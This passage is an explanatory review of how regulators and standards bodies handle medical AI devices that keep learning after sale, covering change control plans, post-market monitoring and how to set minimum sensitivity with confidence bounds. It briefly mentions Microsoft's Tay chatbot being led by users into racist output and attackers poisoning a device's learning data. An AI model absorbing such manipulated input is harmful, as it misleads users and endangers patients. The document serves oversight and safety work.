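Besides access to the live device, the manufacturer also needs reference labels. From the outputs alone, it can see how often the device raises a flag, but not how often the device is right. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) gives a related example. It is a draft by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators. In the example, clinicians keep overriding a device even though its model is performing as expected according to the monitoring data. IMDRF suggests that the manufacturer investigate how the device is working in its clinical setting,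 possibly by interviewing its users.

### What BSI and AAMI recommended

The earliest of these proposals came from BSI, the UK's national standards body, and AAMI, a US non-profit that develops standards for medical technology. They held workshops in London and Washington in the autumn of 2018. The UK device regulator supported the workshops, and FDA experts took part. In the 2019 paper that followed, *The emergence of artificial intelligence and machine learning algorithms in healthcare*, Rowley, Turpin and Walton warned that a learning algorithm's mistaken responses to new data could be harder to identify. They wanted version control or similar oversight to manage this risk.

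The workshop participants were particularly concerned about software that might care for patients unsupervised. They suggested conditional licences for new technologies and a clear declaration of each new version of a learning system, which they also called locking it down. This would give evaluators a fixed version to test. It would also replace continuous learning with a series of releases, which would avoid much of the problem because the system would not change between them.

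Rowley and colleagues also wrote that somebody would have to define acceptable tolerances for a system's outputs, because two systems trained on the same data for the same task may give different answers without either being wrong. The tolerances would set how much difference to accept between such systems and were not a proposed performance limit. Their five recommendations were a task force, a review of existing standards, a standard for terminology, guidance on validation (with particular attention to continuous learning) and a communications plan.

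A year later, AAMI and BSI's *Machine Learning AI in Medical Devices* (2020) warned more explicitly that any system that can learn can also "mislearn", meaning acquire incorrect knowledge. One of its examples was Tay, a Microsoft chat assistant that learned from its users. Microsoft had to disable Tay after pranksters led it to produce racist statements. AAMI and BSI concluded that verification and validation of a medical device had to continue for as long as the device was in use, rather than happen only once before sale.

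This comes close to a warning that learning could take a device below clinically acceptable performance, but neither paper states it explicitly. None of the seven recommendations that AAMI and BSI made in 2020 includes a lower limit on performance or a connection to the manufacturer. Their definition of continuous learning is also rather hopeful, describing a system that tests its assumptions on new data and changes itself when it identifies a potential improvement. Simulations by Adam and colleagues showed that a model whose errors have entered its own labels can appear to improve while it gets worse.

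Later work matches two of the recommendations AAMI and BSI made in 2020. They asked for guidance on applying ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to AI. The IMDRF draft now cites a guide on that subject, AAMI TIR 34971:2023. AAMI and BSI also asked IMDRF to set up a working group on AI, and such a group wrote the draft.

### From boundaries on change to an automatic alarm

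In his 2021 work on learning devices in the RAPS handbook, Koen Cobbaert writes that the manufacturer must specify change boundaries within which the device may alter itself, such as minimum sensitivity and specificity, and a protocol for making the changes. He states that the device's safety and performance are guaranteed as long as it operates inside the boundaries, and that the manufacturer can ensure this through technical means or procedures such as acceptance testing.

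That guarantee depends on somebody measuring performance. Checking that sensitivity is at least 85%, for example, requires a supply of reference labels. The limits on iLet, the insulin-dosing software described earlier, can be enforced without measuring performance. Software can check each dose against a cap of 30 units and block anything higher, without a connection or any information about whether the dose was a good one.

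Cobbaert's boundaries also cover what the device is for. In another example from the RAPS handbook, a device intended to detect frontotemporal dementia gradually learns to detect dementia with Lewy bodies as well. Even if it does this accurately, it has a new purpose and needs a new conformity assessment, the European check that a device meets the legal requirements. A performance limit alone would not catch this change, because the device has left its boundaries by becoming more capable.

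Gilbert and colleagues found a similar structure in the FDA's 2021 action plan for software that learns. They call its use of predetermined change control plans a small shift from the existing system. Any change outside the agreed thresholds still goes through the normal review. They think the approach would keep patients safe, provided the regulator is sufficiently involved in overseeing performance data from actual use.

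All six authors declared an interest in Ada Health, a Berlin company that makes symptom-checking software. They describe regulation as one of the more substantial barriers to adopting such products. Their support for a route with fewer repeat reviews is therefore unsurprising and carries less weight than their insistence on oversight by the regulator.

The most concrete proposal is a hypothetical stroke tool described by Prinz and colleagues. The software analyses CT images of the brain's blood vessels in an emergency department. When it finds a possible blockage of a major vessel, it recommends that the radiologist look at those images. The manufacturer wants the model to learn from scans made on a second company's CT machine during the first six months of use. Its change plan contains several controls:

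- Images from the second machine must meet acceptance criteria before the model learns from them.
- Radiologists review the images for blocked vessels within a specified period.
- The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria for selected measures of the model's quality and monitors them continuously.
- An automatic alarm sounds when the measures fall below a critical value, and instructions set out what to do next.

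The notified body in the example considers the planned changes significant enough to require a new assessment in principle, but it approves them in advance because the controls appear sufficient. Learning from patients outside the plan, such as a different age group, would in principle still need a new assessment.

The radiologists' review matters as much as the alarm because it supplies the reference labels. The radiologists would need to read every image from the second machine, not just those the software flagged. Otherwise, blockages the software missed would not be counted, and the alarm might never sound.

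However, Prinz and colleagues mention the alarm only in their example. In their formal recommendations, they ask for sufficient measures against new risks and effective surveillance after the device goes on sale. They do not give a critical value, name the quality measures, or say who receives the alarm or whether the tool keeps running in the meantime.

The IMDRF draft, dated 7 April 2026, extends the idea to adaptable devices in general. It says it is important for manufacturers to specify indicators that measure whether the model still performs within an acceptable range. Where feasible, there should be indicators for relevant patient groups and for each site, as well as for overall performance. This would help with the old-scanner problem described earlier.

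IMDRF is less firm about what to do when a model leaves the range, writing only that manufacturers "may also consider" procedures for correcting it. A company could therefore follow the draft closely, find that its device performs unacceptably, and have no plan for responding. The draft also has no legal force of its own, since IMDRF describes it as neither regulation nor guidance and lets each country decide which parts to adopt.

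### How strongly each document asks for monitoring

All of these authors favour some monitoring after a device goes on sale, but with very different degrees of commitment.

| Source | What the manufacturer would monitor | Strength of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Rowley and colleagues | Continuous performance | A point raised at the workshops |
| AAMI and BSI | Performance in actual use | A "key strategy", but not one of the seven recommendations |
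| RAPS | Performance and drift, for example through an audit trail | Something a manufacturer "may want" for troubleshooting |
| Gilbert and colleagues | Performance in actual use, with the regulator overseeing the data | Necessary for the approach to be safe |
| Prinz and colleagues | Effective surveillance after sale | A condition for making planned changes without a new assessment |
| IMDRF | Local monitoring, with data also going to central repositories | An arrangement that "may be worthwhile" |

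Prinz and colleagues come closest to making monitoring a condition of learning. But surveillance can be effective without a permanent connection to the manufacturer. The manufacturer might instead collect a file of results from each hospital every month, or send someone to review a sample of cases. This could be quick enough for a model that changes once a quarter. If the model changed every week, a monthly file would include results from several versions that had already been replaced.

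Of the six sources, only IMDRF describes sending data to a central store as well as monitoring on site. It also warns that continuous data flows and cloud connections for model updates can give attackers more ways into a device. Someone might alter the data the device learns from, and the manufacturer might mistake the resulting loss of performance for natural drift. The precautions IMDRF mentions include hosting the device locally where possible and grouping changes into batches so that it updates less often.

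These precautions still allow connected monitoring, because a model can run on the hospital's own computers and send the manufacturer only its results. A device without a connection is also at risk if it learns locally, because someone may have tampered with the data it learns from. An attacker could do more harm through a connection that lets the manufacturer change the model than through one that only sends results out of the hospital, so the two should not be treated as a single requirement.

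IMDRF notes that the manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring, but the hospital often has to collect much of the data. If the hospital does not share the data, the manufacturer cannot check how the device is performing. Gilbert and colleagues write that Europe's system for monitoring performance in actual use is less established than the US system, and that European data protection needs its own solutions.

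### Who sets the number

The manufacturer would choose the limit, and Cobbaert expects it to show why its chosen values are valid, given the current clinical state of the art and the device's intended purpose. In the stroke example, the notified body reviews the plan that contains the values. Prinz and colleagues recognise that notified bodies would need criteria for assessing such a plan, and they ask the European Commission's Medical Device Coordination Group to publish them. Without these criteria, two notified bodies could accept different limits for similar devices.

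The manufacturer knows the device best, but it also loses most if the device breaches the limit, so it has a reason to propose a low one. This makes independent review important. IMDRF lists considerations that a reviewer could use to judge whether performance is adequate, including how serious the condition is, whether another check would catch an error, and whether treatment follows automatically from the output. These considerations suggest that an autonomous device for a deadly condition should face a stricter limit than a tool whose every finding a specialist confirms. Neither they nor any of the other proposals provide a numerical limit.

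A suitable limit can also change as the device learns. In the RAPS handbook, Cobbaert gives the example of software that reads the curves from PCR tests, which detect genetic material, in plant, animal and human samples. Further training makes it especially good at reading tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. If someone then offers it for that specific purpose, it must meet a higher standard of performance to count as state of the art, so the minimum that was adequate for the general claim is now too low.

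The proposals also differ on how long performance must be poor before anyone acts. In the stroke example, the alarm sounds as soon as the measures fall below the critical value. IMDRF gives the example of sustained degradation that occurs with a particular frequency over a specified time. The choice matters considerably when there are few cases. One example is the hospital with 20 blocked arteries a month, with the limit set at a measured sensitivity of 85%.

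| Rule, applied over two months | Chance of an alarm if sensitivity is still 90% | Chance of an alarm if sensitivity has fallen to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm after any month below 85% | 25% | 83% |
| Alarm only if both months are below 85% | 2% | 35% |

The immediate alarm catches most real falls but often sounds when nothing is wrong, and staff may learn to ignore it. The slower rule avoids nearly all the false alarms but misses the fall about two times in three. Two manufacturers could therefore state the same limit of 85% and give patients very different protection. To judge a limit, a regulator needs to know the number of cases and the length of the measuring period as well as the percentage.

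The proposals leave unclear what happens to a device once its performance falls below the limit. Cobbaert, like Gilbert and colleagues, would send a change outside the boundaries for fresh review. This works for an update that the manufacturer is still testing, but a device that learns continuously has already made the change, and may have used it on patients, before anyone measures the result. Cobbaert suggests telling users whether they can reject a change or return to an earlier state, and IMDRF wants the infrastructure to allow for rollback. Neither requires the hospital to stop using the device during the review.

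## What regulators allow and require

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom forbids medical devices that keep learning in use. Before selling one, a manufacturer must convince a regulator or notified body that the device will stay safe as it changes. Once it is on sale, the manufacturer must at least collect and report evidence of harm. None of the three jurisdictions sets a sensitivity, or any other figure, that all learning devices must maintain.

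Statutes and regulations bind everyone who sells a device, but in the United States most of the detail about devices that keep learning is in guidance and discussion papers. Guidance explains how a regulator intends to apply the law, and a company may take another approach if it still meets the legal standard. Regulators use discussion papers to ask for opinions, and these papers aren't binding.

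### United States: approving a change before anyone makes it

The American approach began with the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper of April 2019. The agency wrote that its usual review was not designed for software that adapts. It proposed that a manufacturer submit two extra documents with its first application. One would describe how the software might change, within a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The other would set out the data and procedures for making those changes safely. Such a plan could not cover every change. For example, a program that uses skin photographs to manage the healing of scars could not rely on one to start diagnosing melanoma, where a wrong answer is far more dangerous.

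The FDA also distinguished learning from updating. Software learns when it derives a change from new cases, and it updates when the changed version goes into use. A manufacturer can test the software between the two steps, so it could learn continuously while only versions that passed the test reached patients.

In 2019 the FDA expected manufacturers to report to it periodically on the updates they had made and the device's performance. It added in a footnote that new ways of reporting might require further legal powers.

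The first predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them a legal basis only in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section exempts changes made under an authorised plan from needing a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices.

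Section 515C also allows the FDA to require performance standards for changes made under a plan, and notification if the device does not work as the plan intended. The FDA can therefore require a performance limit, but Congress left it to decide when to do so.

### The three parts of a change plan

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It replaced the FDA's December 2024 version, which has the same title and asks for the same three parts:

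- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each with its own test. A company might plan to retrain the model on new patients from the same population, or to accept images from another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use, and the agency has become stricter about this. In 2019 it was willing to consider plans that moved a device from spotting early signs of a disease to helping to diagnose it definitively, or that extended the device to a new group of patients.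 By 2024 it believed that most changes to a device's indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, would be hard to assess in advance.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), an FDA webinar, describes a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of an imaging drug. The system's change control plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity do not fall below a preset level. The manufacturer retrains the software, which then processes images 20% faster and performs statistically as well as before. The manufacturer records the change and needs no new submission. To sell a version for use with a different dose of the drug, it has to apply again, because the plan does not mention dosing.

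The lower performance limit in that example applies only to testing before release, so it would not catch a fall in sensitivity that appeared in hospitals a year later, after a change in patients or equipment.

The FDA wants each new version compared with the original device as well as with the version just before it. If a company compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates that each lowered sensitivity by half a percentage point could lower it by five points in total without any single drop looking serious. Similarly, a competitor that seeks clearance by comparison with a device that has a PCCP must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

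If a version fails its test and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company must record the result and keep the version out of use. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible if, for example, a file was corrupted, but a company that found enough reasons to repeat a test could eventually pass by luck.

The guidance is voluntary, but a company must follow its authorised plan. It departs from the plan if, for example, it releases a change after retraining goes wrong or a new version misses its performance target. The device would then generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that nobody may sell, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court injunction.

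PCCPs are optional, as Paulsen and colleagues point out. If the FDA and the company cannot agree on a plan during review, the agency may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. The current guidance also explains when a modification requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

### When the software releases its own updates

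The FDA's 2024 guidance covers changes that software implements automatically, which the agency also calls continuous learning. The FDA says only that it "will consider" plans for such changes, and it acknowledges that they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers define boundaries or "guardrails" for automatic updates and discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

The plan also has to state whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. The manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify any local changes. It should also state how often it expects changes, which can range from once a year or less for a mainly locked device to continuous adaptation.

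The FDA does not relax its testing requirements for automatic changes, so the protocol still needs acceptance criteria and test cases that the model has not learned from. If no person reviews the updates, the software would have to run the test itself and block any update that failed. If each hospital's copy learns separately, the manufacturer may need labelled cases from every site, and the guidance leaves it to work out how to supply them.

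Users should know that the device can change. The FDA recommends that the labelling mention the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), summarise current performance after a change, and explain how users will learn of changes, for instance through a version history. A version history works well for two releases a year, but a model that changed every night would add 365 entries a year, and few clinicians would read them.

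### What the FDA can demand after approval

US regulations require manufacturers to report some malfunctions, and any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Reporting depends on someone connecting the harm with the device, but if a cancer-detection model starts to miss more cancers, each missed cancer may look like an ordinary diagnostic error.

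Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to carry out surveillance of a moderate-risk or high-risk device. It can do so if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, or if the device will have significant use in children, stays implanted for more than a year, or supports life outside a medical facility. After receiving the order, the manufacturer has 30 days to submit a surveillance plan.

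A tool that looks for blocked brain arteries could plausibly meet the first condition. But surveillance is required only once the FDA orders it, and normally for no more than 36 months, so a device that learns for ten years would still be learning after the required surveillance ended.

A PCCP can close part of this gap. Paulsen and colleagues include a device monitoring plan among the update procedures that a protocol may contain. If the FDA authorises a PCCP that includes such a plan, the manufacturer must carry out the monitoring. But the 2024 guidance calls for real-world monitoring only "as applicable", so two manufacturers of similar devices could have different monitoring duties.

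On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. The topics included performance metrics, data sources and triggers for reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*. They also included ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA asked because existing evaluation methods give a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The request imposed no requirements, but it suggests that the FDA had not settled how large a fall in performance should lead to a reassessment.

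### Less proof before approval in return for monitoring

In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices built around models that generate text or other content. The agency states that the paper changes no policy and does not address whether the FDA has the legal powers to carry out the ideas in it. Comments are due by 19 October 2026.

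These devices can change in more ways than an ordinary image classifier. They may keep adjusting to live data from the place where they are used (National Law Review, 2026). Mondaq (2026) lists changes to prompts and to the rules that restrict the output, as well as updates to the foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company may supply. When that company updates the model, the device can behave differently even though neither its manufacturer nor the hospital has changed anything.

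The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after sale. The paper describes three kinds of monitoring. The manufacturer could periodically repeat its original benchmark tests and compare the results with preset thresholds. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The manufacturer could also watch for drift. The FDA asks whether other software might do some of the supervising.

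Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues strongly for trading some study before approval for monitoring afterward. Such a study measures one version on one population, months before launch, whereas monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. This argument is strongest for devices that keep learning. But Innolitics has a commercial interest, because it helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, and it openly welcomes the time and money sponsors would save.

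The main objection is that patients are exposed to a device that may be unsafe while the evidence is being collected. Suppose hospitals use a device 10,000 times a month, and it makes serious errors in 3% of uses although everyone believes the rate is 1%. That is 200 more errors a month than expected. Clinicians who review 100 random outputs a month will find about three errors in the first month instead of one, a difference that could be due to chance. After three months they will have found about nine instead of three, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 times if the rate were really 1%. By then the device will have made 600 extra errors. A larger sample would reveal the problem sooner, but reviewing it would take up more of the clinicians' time that the trade was supposed to save.

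The harm from those errors depends on the task. The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and by the consequences of a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would rank as lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acted with equal independence. But Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring, or how the levels correspond to its existing device classes. Manufacturers therefore can't yet tell how much monitoring the FDA would require in return for accepting a given amount of uncertainty.

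There are also reasons to doubt that the trade will happen soon. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a regulatory specialist writes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data from after approval to fill some gaps, but that in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to accept this. She thinks the monitoring controls may need new legal powers. She also points out that the current quality rules call for a device to be verified again when the manufacturer changes its design. A generative device may get worse without any distinct design change, so those rules would not trigger a new test.

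The 2019 discussion paper took more than five years to become final guidance. Covington expects that formal policy on generative devices could also take months or years.

### European Union: change approval under the Medical Device Regulation

European manufacturers of AI devices face two laws, but only the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 fully applies so far. Under its most widely used assessment route, the notified body that certified a device must approve any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about the change while it is still being planned.

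A model that changes itself cannot stop for a notified body to approve each change, so the only practical way to comply is for the notified body to approve a range of changes at the start, as in the stroke example by Prinz and colleagues. The MDR has no procedure for this comparable to section 515C in the United States.

The German notified bodies have softened their position slightly since 2022. In late 2024, they revised their questionnaire on AI devices with Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies. They still do not consider devices that learn in the field certifiable, but they now make an exception if the manufacturer takes measures to keep the device within the scope the manufacturer has validated. This is their practice rather than law, but a manufacturer that cannot persuade a notified body cannot sell the device.

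Once a device is on sale, the MDR requires its manufacturer to actively collect and analyse data on it throughout its lifetime rather than wait for complaints. Annex III requires a surveillance plan with "suitable indicators and threshold values" for continually reassessing the balance of benefit and risk. For devices in the higher-risk classes, the manufacturer must update its safety report every year.

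Those threshold values are the closest thing European device law has to a lower limit on performance. The manufacturer chooses both the indicator and the value, so it could monitor complaint rates and never measure sensitivity. Crossing the threshold leads to a reassessment, during which the device can stay in use. If the manufacturer concludes that the device no longer conforms to the regulation, it must correct, withdraw or recall it.

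### European Union: what the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 directly addresses continuous learning in several articles that apply to high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it, as is the case for most diagnostic software.

Article 15 of the Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. This wording fits the false alarms that become false labels in the simulations by Adam and colleagues. It fits less well when correct alerts lead to treatment that hides the patient's risk, because those alerts were not biased. A lawyer could argue that the article covers only the first case, but a cautious manufacturer would guard against both.

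The same article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the manufacturer must declare in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The manufacturer chooses the figures, as under the MDR.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act is similar to the American PCCP. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, a change does not count as a substantial modification when the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Unlike the FDA's guidance, this exception is in the law itself, but it gives less detail on how to test the changes. The MDR's separate rule on approving changes also applies, so a manufacturer could satisfy Article 43(4) and still need its notified body's approval.

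Article 72 obliges the provider to collect and analyse performance data systematically over the system's lifetime to check whether it still complies. The data may come from hospitals that use the system. Article 26 requires those hospitals to monitor the system according to its instructions and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, to inform the provider and suspend use. The requirement to suspend use is firmer than any instruction to stop in the earlier proposals, but it depends on the hospital recognising the risk.

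*MDCG 2025-6*, non-binding guidance issued in June 2025 by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board, explains how to apply the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) together. A manufacturer can build the monitoring that the AI Act requires into the surveillance system it already runs under the MDR.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

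In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different list in the AI Act as part of a reform of the MDR. Most of the high-risk duties would then apply to devices only to the extent that the Commission wrote them into the device rules. Under that proposal, a manufacturer designing a learning device for 2028 could not assume that Articles 15, 43 and 72 of the Act would apply to it as they stand.

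### United Kingdom: general surveillance rules and a search for better ones

Great Britain has had stricter surveillance rules since 16 June 2025. The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) Regulations 2024 require manufacturers to keep a surveillance plan, gather data on their devices in use and review them periodically. Manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner if someone has died or there is a serious threat to public health. The rules apply to all kinds of device, with no separate provisions for AI that learns. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

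Great Britain also accepts devices that carry the European CE mark, so a notified body's decision about a learning device can determine whether British hospitals may buy it.

In October 2023 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada published five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which describe changes to a device in advance. Under these principles, a plan should be focused, transparent, and based on risk and evidence, and should take account of the device's whole life. The principles do not by themselves exempt a manufacturer from a new assessment.

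The MHRA has been studying monitoring through its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators try out difficult cases together before settling on rules. The pilot included the Federated AI Monitoring Service, made by the company Newton's Tree to detect problems such as drift in AI that hospitals already use. Such a service matters because the hospital, rather than the manufacturer, often holds the data. The Airlock can inform later guidance, but participants must still follow the surveillance rules.

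In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission to advise on how to regulate AI in healthcare. Making its recommendations binding requires new legislation or action by the regulator under its existing powers. *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026), an opinion article in *PharmaTimes*, describes 2026 as a year in which the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use. Harvey thinks this could benefit patients and developers, but only if somebody enforces the monitoring and pays for it. The US part of that move still consisted largely of discussion papers, and the EU part included a delay.

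### Who must monitor, and against what number

Regulators can write a minimum accuracy into law, as the FDA did for integrated continuous glucose monitors, the type of sensor that supplies iLet with its readings. The manufacturer must show, with 95% confidence, that more than 87% of readings across the measuring range fall within 20% of the true blood value. This is feasible because all these sensors measure the same thing and a laboratory can check their readings. AI devices do many different jobs, so one figure for all of them would make little sense. A figure for each type, such as software that detects blocked brain arteries, would be more realistic.

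| Binding rules | Who must monitor | What triggers a new review | Numerical limit for learning devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer must report harm. It must also monitor performance if its authorised plan or a section 522 order requires this. | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and is outside an authorised PCCP | No general figure. A PCCP can contain the manufacturer's own. |
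| EU, Medical Device Regulation | The manufacturer, throughout the device's lifetime | A change that could affect safety, performance or conditions of use | None. The manufacturer sets threshold values in its surveillance plan. |
| EU, AI Act (for medical devices, from August 2028 at present) | The manufacturer, with hospitals monitoring use and reporting risks | A substantial modification, unless the manufacturer determined the change in advance | None. The manufacturer defines test thresholds and declares accuracy. |
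| Great Britain | The manufacturer, under a surveillance plan | A change that could affect conformity with the safety requirements or the conditions of use | None |

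## Setting the lowest acceptable performance and testing updates against it

The law leaves the manufacturer to decide what number counts as "clinically acceptable" performance. It helps to consider the number of patients first, then percentages.

A hypothetical stroke-triage tool analyses CT scans of the brain's blood vessels and alerts a specialist when it detects a possible occlusion, a blockage of a large artery. Of every 1,000 scans, 50 (5%) show an occlusion. The regulator approved the tool with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 90%, and the manufacturer proposes a minimum acceptable sensitivity of 85%.

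| Per 1,000 scans | At approval (92%) | At the floor (85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusions flagged | 46 | 42.5 |
| Occlusions missed | 4 | 7.5 |
| False alarms, at 90% specificity | 95 | 95 |

A difference of seven percentage points nearly doubles the number of missed occlusions. A hospital that does 2,000 of these scans a year would miss seven more, and 40 such hospitals would miss 280 more.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a patient the tool misses. The FDA's letter authorising ContaCT, a real product of this kind from Viz.ai, makes clinicians responsible for viewing the full images and evaluating the patient. A radiologist should therefore still find the occlusion, but later. The delay is short if someone reads every scan within 15 minutes, but can last hours if scans taken at night wait until morning.

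### A floor, a margin, or a comparison with ordinary care

A fixed floor such as 85% is easy to state and stays the same when the model changes. But a tool approved at 92% can lose almost seven points without triggering any action.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides whether each retrained version of a model may be released. In its sepsis example, the original model had a sensitivity of 0.723, and the lowest acceptable value was 0.65. A later version scored 0.702. A rule that checked only the minimum would have approved it, but the software also allowed a loss of no more than 0.015 from the original, so it sent the version for clinical review. The next version scored 0.697, yet the full system approved it and raised a separate alarm about the model already in use. If the system had no such alarm, the same rules would have sent this version for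 review too. The thresholds were illustrative and nobody used the model on patients, but the example shows how adding a rule can weaken an existing one.

Setting the limit a fixed margin below the approved version's score keeps later versions close to the performance that the regulator reviewed. With a margin of three points, the stroke tool, approved at 92%, could not fall below 89%. But a margin does not ensure that the original was good enough, and a tool approved at 78% could fall to 75% under the same rule. The approved version's score is also an estimate. If the stroke tool scored 92% partly by luck, later versions will be compared with a figure higher than its true performance.

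The most basic comparison is between care with the device and care without it, which tests whether patients are better off when the hospital uses it. For ContaCT, the FDA considered evidence that the software could notify a specialist sooner. Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a summary of the agency's file, reports that in 44 patients whose occlusion the software had found, the mean time from scan to notification was 7 minutes with the software and 59 minutes under standard care.

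This comparison sets a very low bar for a triage tool. Suppose the invented tool saves the same 51 minutes for each occlusion it flags and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving across all patients with an occlusion is then 47 minutes at 92% sensitivity, 44 minutes at 85%, and 26 minutes at 50%, so a tool that missed half of all occlusions would still beat ordinary care. The calculation also assumes that staff treat a scan without an alert as they did before they had the tool. If they are reassured by the lack of an alert, the patients it misses will wait longer than before. That delay could not appear in the ContaCT comparison, because the software had flagged all 44 patients in it. The FDA has since sent health care providers a letter titled *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*.

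The stroke tool therefore needs both a minimum performance level and a limit on how far it can fall below the approved version, and the stricter of the two applies. Comparing the tool with ordinary care is more useful for deciding whether to have it at all. That comparison also becomes harder to repeat, because once every hospital has such a tool, nobody is collecting data on care without one.

### Who judges the number, and what false alarms cost

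Statistical analysis can estimate how likely it is that sensitivity has fallen below 85%, but it can't settle whether 3.5 more delayed stroke patients per 1,000 scans is tolerable. The manufacturer can propose a figure, but stroke physicians, radiologists and patients should also help decide. Stroke physicians know what a delay does to the brain, radiologists know how soon they would find the occlusion without the AI, and patients bear the consequences.

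Afdideh and colleagues would derive real thresholds from a formal hazard analysis, published clinical benchmarks, or both. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) want hospitals to set up units to look after their AI. Their list of participants includes clinicians, administrators, IT staff, biostatisticians, developers and regulators, but not patients. Their example of a specification is that a model's predicted blood pressure should be within 5 mmHg of the observed value 95% of the time.

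Some published limits have no clinical basis. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* recalibrated its COVID-19 models whenever a measure of calibration error exceeded 0.03, a threshold chosen by trying different settings and keeping the one that worked best for the models. This is a sensible way to schedule updates, but doctors can't use it to judge how wrong a survival estimate may be before it misleads a family.

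A sensitivity floor also needs a limit on false alarms, because a tool can meet any sensitivity floor by flagging every scan. Suppose the manufacturer lowers the stroke tool's alert threshold, so that sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity falls to 80%. The tool now misses two occlusions per 1,000 scans instead of four, but it raises 190 false alarms instead of 95. Specialists get about 48 extra interruptions for each extra occlusion flagged. If they would accept at most 20, the change isn't worth making. Specialists who receive too many false alarms may also respond more slowly to the true ones, and the tool's sensitivity would not reflect that delay.

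### Why the floor should apply to a confidence bound

A small test gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. Suppose a retrained stroke tool has a true sensitivity of 82%. On a test set with 50 occlusions, it would still score above 85% about 30% of the time, and a rule based only on the score would accept the update.

The safer rule requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 85%. With 50 occlusions, the tool must find at least 48, which the 82% version would do in fewer than one test in 200. But a good version, with a true sensitivity of 92%, would pass only 23% of the time. With 200 occlusions, it must find at least 181 and would pass about 80% of the time. Collecting 200 occlusions takes about 4,000 consecutive scans, unless the manufacturer picks known cases from an archive.

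Whether a product passes can depend on whether the floor applies to the estimate or to the lower bound of its interval. ContaCT's sensitivity was 87.8%, with an interval from 81.2% to 92.5%. StrokeSENS, a similar product, had a sensitivity of 89.4%, with an interval from 85.3% to 93.5%, based on 217 occlusions, according to Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO*. Both would pass an 85% floor for the estimate, but only StrokeSENS would pass one for the lower bound. Neither product had to meet such a floor. A floor for the estimate leaves patients with the risk that the estimate is too high, while a floor for the lower bound puts the burden of uncertainty on the manufacturer, the only party that can reduce it by testing more cases.

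### Separate floors for subgroups and sites

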